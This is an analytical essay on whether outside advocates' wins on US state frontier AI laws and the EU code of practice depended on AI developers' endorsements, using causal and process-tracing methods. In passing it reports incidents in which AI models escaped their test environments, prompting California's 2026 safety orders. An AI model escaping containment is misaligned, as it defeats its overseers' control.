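# Did outside advocates' AI policy wins depend on frontier developers' endorsement?

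## The laws, the advocates and the companies

Frontier AI laws regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. California enacted the first frontier AI law in the United States in September 2025, New York's governor signed a second that December, and Illinois added a third in July 2026. The European Union already had a general AI law, and in July 2025 it published a code of practice for frontier developers. Outside advocates, groups that campaign for AI rules but build no frontier models, pressed for the state laws. Some developers then endorsed them, meaning they said publicly that a named bill should become law. Most of the large developers signed the European code.

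One explanation for these laws is that the advocates won them. Three outside groups sponsored the California bill. Illinois lawmakers adopted an audit requirement that advocates had sought without success in both earlier states, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, an update from a firm that tracks state legislation. Another explanation is that the companies allowed the laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, found that the heaviest state proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice had passed. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed the California bill, it wrote that the requirements would formalize what it and many other developers already did. An endorsement may also change what a law demands without deciding whether it passes, or it may come when the win is already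 secure.

### What the three state laws share

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, set the pattern. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lays out its terms. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates also took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on large developers. Each must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it tests for catastrophic risk, responds to bad results, protects unreleased models from theft and handles incidents. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. Frontier developers below the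 revenue threshold have to produce only a shorter report on the model's intended uses and restrictions.

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades the control of its developer or user. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law protects employees who work on these risks and report them,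 and it caps the civil penalty at $1 million. It doesn't set a safety standard that models must meet. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), explains the reasoning: developers hold much of the technical expertise, so they design the safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check the claims.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's SB 315 follow this template closely. MultiState describes the three laws' definitions, requirements and enforcement as nearly identical; in each state only the attorney general can enforce the law, and private citizens cannot sue under it. Illinois also sets its threshold for large developers at $500 million, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three laws let a developer meet certain duties by complying with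 substantially equivalent federal standards instead, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). However, CSIS lists the RAISE Act as an exception to the general pattern of whistleblower protection and gives the act's deadline for incident reports as 72 hours. Only Illinois requires a third-party audit, in which an independent body checks that the developer follows its own framework, starting in 2028.

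The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) says the three laws appear to be intentionally coordinated. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, compares them more fully in the institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He considers mandatory transparency the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

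### The European code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that independent experts drafted with companies and other interested parties. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission presents it as a way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds them whether they sign or not. The code's chapters on transparency and copyright concern every provider of general-purpose models. Its third and last chapter, on safety and security, concerns only the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. This is the chapter that resembles the American laws, although CSIS points out that the European rules cover more models and also include societal harms such as large-scale manipulation.

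The Commission lists 21 companies as signatories of the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

### Who took part

In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is its author. Bills often also have sponsors, outside groups that help draft them and campaign for them. SB 53's author was Senator Scott Wiener, and its sponsors were Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Encode, which the committee's analysis lists under its older name, Encode Justice, began as a youth campaign on AI. Secure AI Project works on safety legislation for advanced models, and Economic Security California Action campaigns mostly on economic policy. In New York, the RAISE Act originated with Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes,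 according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

*California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) repeats an estimate that the advocates have the equivalent of only 15 full-time staff working on AI safety legislation in California. They do have allies, and the committee recorded support for SB 53 from a large coalition of civil society, labor and AI safety groups.

The developers do not act as a bloc. Anthropic said in its endorsement of SB 53 that it would prefer federal law, but that AI would keep advancing while Washington tried to reach agreement. OpenAI later backed the common state template as the basis of a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". The opening summary of the committee's analysis lists Anthropic as a supporter of SB 53 and mentions no other frontier developer on either side. But Senator Scott Wiener's office said the bill codified voluntary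 commitments to safety testing that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all made.

Trade associations, which lobby on behalf of many member companies, often oppose bills that individual developers endorse. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53 outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) took the position known in Sacramento as "oppose unless amended", meaning they would drop their opposition in exchange for changes. OODA Loop's *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53* reports that the Consumer Technology Association was also lobbying against the bill when Anthropic endorsed it. In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, while a TechNet representative told a committee on May 20, 2026 that the audit requirement would force private firms into "highly subjective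 determinations" without national standards, as Capitol News Illinois reported. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the opposition there as a fierce technology lobby that did not include those two companies. A developer that takes no public position on a bill may therefore still have an association lobbying on its behalf.

### How a state bill becomes law, and where a company can act

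The procedure varies slightly by state but follows the same outline. A legislator introduces a bill, a committee examines it, and the full chamber votes. The second chamber then repeats the process. If both agree on one text, it goes to the governor, who can sign or veto it. Companies can intervene at every stage and after the law is in force.

The first stage is drafting, when a company can propose language before a bill exists or while its text is not yet settled. Anthropic did something similar when it published a model transparency framework as a recommendation to legislators. CSIS includes the framework in its comparison because it appeared during the main debates on the state bills and Anthropic meant it to inform them.

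In committee, companies and associations file letters of support or opposition, testify and bargain over amendments. SB 53 changed substantially at this stage. The Assembly committee had approved an earlier version 10 to 0, and the bill returned to it on September 11, 2025, with amendments dated September 5. The committee's staff listed more than a dozen ways the legislature had narrowed the text to meet opponents' concerns, including removing an audit requirement that would have begun in 2030. They also cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. Anthropic endorsed the bill on September 8, after the amendments but before the hearing.

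A floor vote offers less room for bargaining. Companies can still try to persuade individual members, or to shrink the majority so that the governor feels freer to veto the bill. These laws have usually passed by large majorities. An earlier version of SB 53 passed the California Senate 37 to 0, and SB 315 passed the Illinois House unanimously and the Illinois Senate almost unanimously, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

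The main veto point is the governor, who can stop a bill alone unless a supermajority of legislators overrides the veto. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and stricter bill. A governor can also change a bill. When Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener thanked his administration for "working with us to refine the legislation", according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). New York has a more formal method, the chapter amendment, in which the governor signs a bill on the condition that the legislature will enact agreed changes afterwards. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on that condition on December 19, 2025, and the amendment became law in March 2026, as IAPP's *The new frontier* recounts. The amendment brought New York's text close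 to California's.

At the last stage, compliance, each developer decides how much to promise and how precisely, because SB 53 leaves the content of a safety framework largely to the company. Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It did so on the day Hochul signed the New York bill, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. A company that dislikes a state law can also ask Congress to preempt it, which means overriding it with federal law.

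### From the 2024 veto to December 2026

Congress has considered preempting state AI laws several times. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation, a result the Carnegie Endowment (2025) called a dramatic collapse. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would have suspended state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft that September combined preemption with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

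California meanwhile moved toward stricter rules. After a series of incidents in which AI models escaped their test environments, Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to draft new safety plans. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier, including its "kill switch". In November the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over its July breach of the AI platform Hugging Face. The suit relies on general consumer-protection and nuisance law, and a lawyer quoted by Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*, considers its arguments novel and untested.

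The recommendations that Newsom had ordered came two days after the suit. They include state-set baseline standards, mandatory independent oversight, emergency shutdown authority and a power to cap AI systems' development of their own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of Secure AI Project, was among the advocates who urged the state to write them into law (Newsroom America, *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January*, 2026). On December 1 Newsom announced another executive order, to prepare agencies for bills that have not yet passed. Wolffe thought any special session to pass them would more likely fall to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who has promised to move quickly (*With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety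 rules*, 2026).

The table lists these events in order, with each developer's position. Anthropic's 2024 entry reflects the "mixed feelings" that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described in KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. A dash means the accounts named above record no position in the company's own name, not that the company was neutral.

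| Date | Event | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | Opposed the bill | Mixed | Opposed the bill | Opposed the bill | Owner Elon Musk backed the bill |
| July 2025 | US Senate rejects moratorium on state AI laws, 99–1 | – | Opposed the moratorium | – | – | – |
| July 10, 2025 | EU publishes its code of practice | Signed | Signed | Signed | Not a signatory | Signed safety chapter only |
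| Sept 29, 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | No endorsement before passage | Endorsed on Sept 8 | No endorsement before passage | No endorsement before passage | No endorsement before passage |
| Dec 19, 2025 | Hochul signs the RAISE Act; amendment follows in March 2026 | Voiced support at signing | Voiced support at signing | – | – | – |
| Jan 1, 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | – | First to publish a compliance plan | – | – | – |
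| Late May 2026 | Illinois legislature passes SB 315 | Supported | Supported | – | – | – |
| June 4, 2026 | House draft proposes three-year preemption | – | – | – | – | – |
| July 6, 2026 | Governor JB Pritzker signs SB 315 | Had supported the bill | Had supported the bill | – | – | – |
| Sept 14, 2026 | Press reports Senate draft with preemption and power to block models | – | – | – | – | – |
| Sept 18, 2026 | Newsom orders new safety plans | – | – | – | – | – |
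| Nov 16, 2026 | California sues OpenAI | Said the suit singles it out | – | – | – | – |
| Nov 18, 2026 | California publishes recommendations for stricter rules | – | – | – | – | – |
| Dec 1, 2026 | Newsom announces a further executive order | – | – | – | – | – |

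## What it means for a law to depend on a company's endorsement

A law depends on a company's endorsement if it would have failed, or been less likely to pass, without that endorsement. Nobody can rerun a legislative session without the endorsement to find out. But historians of pensions and health insurance have argued about the same problem for decades, and philosophers and statisticians have worked out what is implied by the claim that a company's support got a bill through.

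### Four claims in one sentence

Someone who says that a law depended on a company's endorsement may mean that the endorsement was necessary, so the bill would have failed without it, or that it was sufficient, so the bill was certain to pass with it. Either claim can be true without the other. For example, a bill may need a developer's support and still fail because of its cost. A weaker claim is that the endorsement made the bill more likely to pass.

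A fourth possibility is closer to what people usually mean by a cause. In *Causes and Conditions*, the philosopher J. L. Mackie (1965) imagines experts who trace a house fire to a short circuit. The short circuit wasn't necessary, because an overturned stove could also have started a fire. It wasn't sufficient either, because a sprinkler in the right place would have stopped the fire. But it was enough together with flammable material and the lack of a sprinkler, and those conditions would not have started a fire without it. Mackie calls such a cause an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of a set of conditions that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

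An endorsement could fit this description. A determined bill author, a friendly majority and a governor who trusts a developer's word that the rules are workable might together be enough to produce a law. A public scandal might produce the same law without any company's endorsement. Mackie adds that saying the short circuit caused this particular fire also means saying that no other sufficient set of conditions was present. Disputes over credit are often about whether another such set was present. A person can still make a causal claim without being able to list every other condition, as the fire experts do.

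The answer also depends on which cases are compared. Wiener's authorship can't explain why Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047, because Wiener wrote both bills, but it might help explain why California acted before other states.

### Passage, content and effect

A company may affect whether a law passes, what it requires, or whether anyone behaves differently afterwards, and it can affect one of these without the others. Medicare, the American health insurance program for older people, would have passed in 1965 without John Byrnes, a Republican congressman close to business, but it would have covered much less. *The “Problem of Preferences”* (Broockman 2012) uses private papers and minutes to reconstruct how it passed. The Democrats' landslide in November 1964 had given them the votes. Byrnes then proposed voluntary insurance for doctors' visits, mainly to give his party an alternative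 to point to. Wilbur Mills, who chaired the House committee considering the bill, surprised everyone by adding Byrnes's plan to it, and the plan became Medicare Part B.

Conversely, a company's endorsement can be necessary for a bill's passage but have no influence on its content. For example, a governor might refuse to sign a bill until a developer supports it, even though the text is already final.

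A law's effect is harder to judge. SB 53 lets each developer write its own safety framework, so its effect depends partly on companies' cooperation, whether or not they endorsed it. An endorsement may signal that a company will cooperate. It may also mean that the company already does what the law requires, as Anthropic said of itself. In that case, the law changes little at the company except to prevent it from dropping those practices. The law may have a larger effect on competitors that didn't endorse it.

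### Two formulas

Statisticians have put numbers on necessity and sufficiency. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity as the chance that an outcome would not have happened without the cause, given that both did happen. The probability of sufficiency applies when neither happened: it is the chance that the cause would have produced the outcome. Let P1 be the probability that a bill becomes law with an endorsement, and P0 the probability without one. Under two assumptions, the formulas are:

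Probability of necessity = (P1 − P0) / P1

Probability of sufficiency = (P1 − P0) / (1 − P0)

A hypothetical bill has a 0.8 chance of enactment if a developer endorses it and a 0.6 chance if none does. Of 100 such bills, 60 would pass either way, 20 would pass only with an endorsement, and 20 would fail regardless. If developers endorse all 100, 80 pass, and 20 of those needed the endorsement, so the probability of necessity is 20/80, or 0.25. If developers endorse none, 40 fail, and an endorsement would have saved 20 of those, so the probability of sufficiency is 20/40, or 0.5.

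So an endorsement can improve a bill's chances a good deal and still turn out to have been unnecessary three times out of four. Someone who wants to know whether a past win depended on a company needs the probability of necessity, while an advocate deciding whether to seek a company's support for a stalled bill needs the probability of sufficiency.

One of the assumptions is monotonicity, which here means that an endorsement never causes a bill to fail that would otherwise have passed. That could be false, for instance if some lawmakers distrust any AI bill that an AI company likes. Without this assumption, Tian and Pearl's formulas give only ranges. The probability of necessity could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.5, and the probability of sufficiency anywhere from 0.5 to 1.

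The other assumption, exogeneity, is that whether a company endorses a bill is unrelated to how likely the bill was to pass without the endorsement. This is hard to believe for real endorsements.

Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a defendant responsible when exposure to something more than doubles the risk of harm, because the probability of necessity is then above one half. By that standard, an endorsement was probably necessary only if it more than doubled a bill's chances. If the assumptions hold, no endorsement can meet that standard when the bill already had a better than even chance without it. Nobody has measured P1 or P0 for any of the state AI laws, and three enacted laws are far too few to estimate them from. The formulas are still useful for checking an argument. Anyone who calls an endorsement decisive is also claiming that the bill would probably have failed without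 it, and should be able to give reasons for thinking so.

### When either supporter would have been enough

Suppose a governor will sign a bill if either a frontier developer or a large union federation supports it, and both do. Either one's support would have been enough without the other's, so neither was necessary. The formula therefore gives each a probability of necessity of zero, even though there would be no law if both had withheld support.

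Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when it has more than one sufficient cause. Mackie gives the example of a man shot by a firing squad, with two bullets passing through his heart at the same moment. People hesitate to say that either bullet killed him, although the two together plainly did. Similarly, if two developers endorse a bill and either endorsement would have been enough, the law may depend on the industry's support without depending on either company's. A finding that a bill would have passed without one developer's support therefore doesn't show that it could have passed with no developer's support.

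A replaceable supporter creates a similar problem but leaves different evidence. In another of Mackie's examples, Smith and Jones cause a crime by committing it, even though the head of their gang would have sent someone else if they had refused. A bill's sponsors may likewise plan to approach a second company or offer a further concession if the first company declines to endorse the bill. If the first company endorses it, the backup plan never appears in the public record, and only the sponsors' notes or recollections would reveal it.

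### Concessions made in advance, and endorsements of likely winners

Even a good comparison of endorsed and unendorsed bills could mislead, for two reasons.

Sponsors may weaken a bill before any company asks them to. Suppose they leave out an audit requirement in the hope of winning a developer's endorsement, and this also softens opposition from trade associations. The endorsement and the softer opposition both improve the bill's chances, but someone comparing it with a stricter, unendorsed bill would attribute the whole difference to the endorsement. They would also miss the company's influence on the content, because the requirement was never drafted and so no amendment shows its removal.

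Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, call such behavior a response to anticipated reactions. They argue that the most important influence is over which options lawmakers consider at all. A company can lose the final vote between two mild bills and still have won, if its likely opposition kept lawmakers from considering a strict one. Their example is old-age pensions in the American states before the New Deal. By 1929 six states had pension laws, which advocates could have counted as victories. But to get them, reformers had agreed to let each county decide whether to pay, and only about 1,000 people nationwide received anything. Businesses could sometimes influence state politicians without lobbying, because the politicians feared that employers would move elsewhere.

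The other problem is that companies may endorse bills they expect to pass anyway. In January 1964, a representative of the US Chamber of Commerce told Congress that "we do not need social security medicine." In May 1965, after the Democrats' 1964 landslide, he said the Chamber agreed that some retired people had trouble paying for care, and he argued for larger cash benefits. Broockman found that business groups had not come to favor Medicare but thought some program was inevitable and wanted a smaller one.

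If companies in the invented example choose strong bills to endorse, those bills might have passed 76 percent of the time without endorsement, rather than 60 percent. In that case, endorsement adds only four percentage points, and the probability of necessity falls from 0.25 to 0.05. Tian and Pearl derive a correction for this bias, but it requires knowing how often the endorsed bills would have passed without endorsement. Medical researchers can estimate the equivalent figure with an experiment, but legislatures don't run such experiments.

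Broockman gives other reasons why a group's public position may differ from its real preference. A group may offer support to get into the negotiations, or accept a law now because of how it will shape later politics. It may also withhold support for a bill it likes in order to win more concessions, so a developer's silence doesn't prove that it opposes the bill. He proposes following each group's statements over time to see whether they change when the bill's prospects do. An endorsement made while the outcome is still open is better evidence of a real preference than one made after the bill already has the votes.

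Some scholars read the Medicare record differently. Chapin (2019), commenting on political scientist Peter Swenson's research, welcomes his finding that federal health programs had significant business backing and that the associations opposing them often lacked strong support from their own members. Associations and individual developers have often disagreed on AI bills too, so an association's opposition to a bill doesn't necessarily mean that developers oppose it.

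### Testing the claim in a single case

With so few laws to compare, most of the evidence has to come from inside each case. Political scientists call this process tracing. They look for evidence that would be expected if one explanation were true and surprising if another were. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) sorts this evidence into four tests, which the table applies to the claim that a governor signed a bill because a frontier developer endorsed it.

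| Test | What the result means | What would count here |
|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Passing or failing shifts the odds slightly | The governor's signing statement mentions the endorsement |
| Hoop | Failing rules the claim out; passing does not prove it | The governor was still undecided on learning of the company's support |
| Smoking gun | Passing confirms the claim; failing only weakens it | A memo from before the signing in which staff advise a veto unless a major developer backs the bill |
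| Doubly decisive | Passing confirms the claim and rules out its rivals; failing rules the claim out | A full record of the decision, in which the governor plans a veto and drops it because of the endorsement alone |

Timing is the easiest necessary condition to check. A law can depend on a company's endorsement only if the company offered its support before the law was signed. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 meets this condition, since it came three weeks before Newsom signed the bill. An endorsement first made at the signing normally fails it, unless the company had privately promised its support earlier.

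Claims about a law's content and its effect need their own evidence. A company's letter asking for particular wording, followed by an amendment that adopts it, would be strong evidence for a claim about content. A claim about effect must at least show that the company's conduct changed.

Doubly decisive evidence is rare, but Collier shows how to approximate it by combining weaker tests. In the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", hoop tests eliminate two suspects in a horse trainer's death, and several minor clues then point to the horse. A researcher could similarly try to rule out that the governor had already decided to sign, or that the amendments alone were persuasive. This works only if the explanations exclude each other, and a 2019 addendum to Collier's article stresses that they often don't. A company may well endorse a bill because of the same amendments that satisfied the governor.

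Fairfield and Charman's *Formal Bayesian process tracing* discusses a way to make these judgments numerical. A researcher assigns a starting probability to each explanation, then adjusts it by how much more likely the evidence would be under one explanation than under the other. Suppose the starting probability that an endorsement was necessary is 0.25. A document three times as likely to exist if the endorsement was necessary than if it wasn't would raise that probability to 0.5, and one 20 times as likely would raise it to about 0.87. A press release thanking the company would hardly change the probability, because politicians thank their supporters whether or not their support was necessary.

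### Who can claim the credit

Much of the testimony about these laws comes from people with a stake in the answer. In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, a 2011 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt warn that all advocates have strong incentives to overstate their own importance, and argue that no successful campaign is the work of a single organization. Companies have an incentive too, because they benefit from a reputation for having made regulation possible. An account deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interest, as when a sponsor admits that a bill was failing until a company stepped in.

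Teles and Schmitt compare two large American campaigns that lasted years, one for health care reform and one for a cap-and-trade law to limit carbon emissions. Health care reform passed in 2010, while the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. The climate campaign's advocates had won substantial support from large businesses, but that support was not sufficient. Teles and Schmitt think the difference between the two results may have been mostly luck.

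Teles and Schmitt conclude that evaluating advocacy takes trained judgment and that no standard method will do. Befani and Stedman-Bryce (2016), in *Process Tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, are more optimistic and offer explicit criteria for deciding how strongly evidence supports a claim to have contributed to an outcome. More radically, Teles and Schmitt suggest evaluating advocates over many years instead of evaluating single campaigns: whether they adapt after a defeat, whether other groups benefit from their work, and whether the laws they win last. Judged in September 2024, SB 1047 was a plain failure for its supporters, but a year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same author.

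## Why a company's endorsement might move lawmakers

Few state legislators can judge whether a frontier developer could comply with a proposed law. They have many other bills to consider, and nearly everyone who explains this one to them wants a particular result. A developer knows more than they do about what compliance would involve, but it also has an interest in avoiding regulation. That interest may give its support weight. Lawmakers expect the developer to object, so when it doesn't, they have some evidence that it could comply.

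### Support from an unlikely source

In *The value of biased information*, the political scientist Randall Calvert (1985) modeled how a rational decision maker should use imperfect advice. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied his model to foreign policy and argued that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot. Her example is an adviser who favors a policy but warns against it. A company that endorses its own regulation does the reverse, supporting a policy it would be expected to oppose.

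Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much the source can matter. Suppose a legislator thinks a bill is as likely to be workable as not, a prior probability of 0.5. A reluctant company endorses workable bills with probability 0.3 and unworkable ones with probability 0.03. An advocate who likes almost any AI safety bill endorses workable ones with probability 0.9 and unworkable ones with probability 0.6. All these numbers are invented. After an endorsement, the probability that the bill is workable is:

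Company: (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.03) ≈ 0.91

Advocate: (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

It may be easier to picture 1,000 bills, half of them workable. The company endorses 165, of which 150 are workable. The advocate endorses 750, of which only 450 are. The same rule gives the legislator's estimate when an endorsement doesn't come:

| | Estimate after an endorsement | Estimate after no endorsement |
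|---|---|---|
| Reluctant company | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| Friendly advocate | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The company's silence is weak evidence about a bill, because the company stays silent on most bills, good or bad. But if an advocate who supports nearly everything declines to support this bill, the legislator should worry. The company's endorsement is strong evidence that a bill is workable, because the company endorses workable bills ten times as often as unworkable ones, while the advocate's ratio is only 1.5. The endorsement has to be more common for workable bills, not just rare. If the company endorsed 3 percent of workable bills and 3 percent of unworkable ones, its endorsement wouldn't help the legislator judge whether a bill was workable.

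An endorsement's effect also depends on who hears it. Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, extended Calvert's model by adding a parliament that has to approve the policymaker's project. As an illustration, suppose the project's merit is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to +10, and only the adviser knows it. An enthusiast with a bias of +6 recommends the project whenever its merit is above −6, so the projects he recommends have an average merit of +2. A skeptic with a bias of −6 recommends it only when its merit is above +6, so the average is +8. A parliament that leans against the project by 3 points would approve it if the skeptic recommended it (8 − 3 = 5) but not if the enthusiast did (2 − 3 = −1).

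The opposite is true for a policymaker who leans toward the project by 3 points. A no from the skeptic means an average merit of −2, which isn't bad enough to change the decision, but a no from the enthusiast means −8, which is bad enough. Calvert emphasized this case, showing that under certain reasonable conditions, a rational decision maker should choose to hear from like-minded advisers.

This suggests that a developer's endorsement of an AI bill matters most to a governor who leans toward a veto. The bill's author is already convinced and learns little from the endorsement, but has good reason to seek it to persuade the governor. Letterie and Swank describe the same trade-off, arguing that policymakers who want information for themselves should consult someone who shares their views, while those who need to persuade a parliament should choose an adviser closer to its swing voter.

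There is some evidence that people discount predictable endorsements, although it comes from elections. Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, found that American newspapers' presidential endorsements moved readers' votes, and that a left-leaning paper's endorsement of a Democrat moved fewer votes than one from a neutral or right-leaning paper. They estimated only a 10 percent chance that The New York Times would endorse George W. Bush in 2000, so its endorsement of Al Gore had minimal impact, according to Nieman Lab (2008). The Denver Post's endorsement of Gore was among the most convincing because, by their estimate, that paper was more likely to endorse Bush.

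Politicians deal with lobbyists constantly and should know whose interests each one serves, so they may respond to endorsements differently from newspaper readers. *Unreliable yet influential?* (Cruz 2026) tests whether an interest group's credibility affects how far it can persuade politicians, which models of lobbying as persuasion usually assume. If legislators treat all lobbying alike, a reluctant company's support carries no extra weight.

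Developers also know things that advocates don't, which gives lawmakers a reason to consult them despite their bias. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult a politically aligned adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may first drop the aligned adviser, because that keeps the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader drops the informed adviser and consults the aligned one instead. A governor might therefore be right to listen to a developer over a friendly advocate, but only if the developer's bias is not too large.

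### Bootleggers and Baptists

In Letterie and Swank's model, the skeptic and the parliament care about the same underlying merit and differ only in how much of it they demand. A company may want something else. The economist Bruce Yandle gave the best-known account of this possibility when he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and antitrust agency. In his example, Baptists support a ban on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers support it because it closes their legal competitors for a day. The two groups need not even speak to each other, and a politician can please both while talking only about morality.

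Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) gave the older example of London's weavers, who gained protection from a Magna Carta requirement for all cloth woven in the realm. Yandle thought industry wanted regulators to protect it from competition, technological change and losses, and that a carefully designed rule could do this while appearing to serve only the public.

A frontier developer could have two self-interested reasons to endorse a bill. The bill might cost its competitors more than it costs the developer, for instance because the developer already tests its models as the bill would require. Or a mild bill might head off a stricter one. The state AI laws place most duties on large developers, so they would do little to hinder start-ups, but they could still burden an equally large rival whose safety practices are weaker.

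Either motive makes an endorsement less informative. Suppose the company in the earlier example would also endorse some unworkable bills because they hurt its rivals more than they hurt the company, which raises its probability of endorsing an unworkable bill from 0.03 to 0.2. Its endorsement then raises the legislator's estimate from 0.5 to only 0.6, no more than the advocate's does. The endorsement loses most of its value as evidence even if the legislator only considers a hidden motive a serious possibility.

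A company that wants to head off stricter rules may also endorse a bill because it is weak, so its endorsement can be a sign that the bill is workable but would change little. Suppose the company endorses 30 percent of bills that would leave its conduct unchanged and 10 percent of bills that would change it. A legislator who thought a bill had a 50 percent chance of changing the company's conduct should lower that estimate to 25 percent after an endorsement. The same endorsement can therefore reasonably reassure a governor who fears overregulation and worry an advocate who fears an empty law.

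Lawmakers can look for clues to a company's motive for endorsing a bill. An endorsement is more persuasive if the bill would impose new costs on the company, or if the company also supported a stricter version. It is less persuasive if the company asked for an exemption that its rivals don't get. None of these clues is conclusive, since a company can think a rule is good for the public and also notice that its competitors would find it harder to follow.

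Even if the bootlegger explanation is correct, the endorsement may have affected passage. *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (Yandle, 1999) argues that lasting social regulation develops when two very different groups both demand it. If that's right, advocates generally need a commercial ally, which can be self-interested and doesn't have to be the regulated company. Auditing firms, for example, would gain from a law that requires audits.

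### A divided industry

An endorsement can also matter to a legislator even if they learn nothing about the bill from it. When all the large developers oppose a bill, opponents can tell a committee that the industry considers compliance impossible. Once one developer supports the bill, that claim is false, and the argument shifts to why the others can't do the same. Trade associations also find it harder to campaign at full strength when an important member disagrees.

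A company may not need to endorse a bill to influence lawmakers. If it stops opposing the bill, it withdraws its lobbyists and its warnings. Dropping its opposition might achieve much of what an endorsement would, and is easier for advocates to get.

Data from other states give some support to this. Butler and Miller (2022) studied more than 26,000 bills in Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin and found that a bill was less likely to get through committee when at least half of the lobbyists on it were opposed, even if others supported it. Cohen, Struthers and colleagues (2024) summarize that result in their study of California, *Can Low-Cost Advocacy Tactics Advance Legislation?* If the balance of opposition matters, one company's change of side would help most when lobbyists are almost evenly split, and less when several associations still oppose the bill on behalf of everyone else.

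Political scientists disagree about whether unity helps business. Robert Dahl argued in 1958 that a group's effectiveness depends partly on its potential for unity. Mark Smith argued in 2000 that business unity hinders success more than it helps. One plausible reason is that issues that unite all of business also tend to attract public attention. *Interest group success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) compared issues on which businesses mostly agreed with issues on which they were split. Business did worse than citizen groups on both, by an estimated gap of about 29 points on the paper's scale when business was united and 21 when it was divided.

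That result counts against the claim that advocates win only when industry splits. It doesn't rule out that a split helps them, because the issues that united industry were different from those that divided it. Industry may have united against the proposals it disliked most, which could also have been the most popular ones.

### Cover for a governor

A governor may believe a bill is workable and still fear that signing it will drive investment away. The political scientist Charles Lindblom pointed out in 1977 that private companies make most of the important investment decisions in a capitalist economy, which gives officials a reason to accommodate business before anyone lobbies them. Hacker and Pierson showed in their history of state pensions how strong this fear could be when employers could move elsewhere. A governor whose state is home to most of the leading AI companies has the same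 reason for caution.

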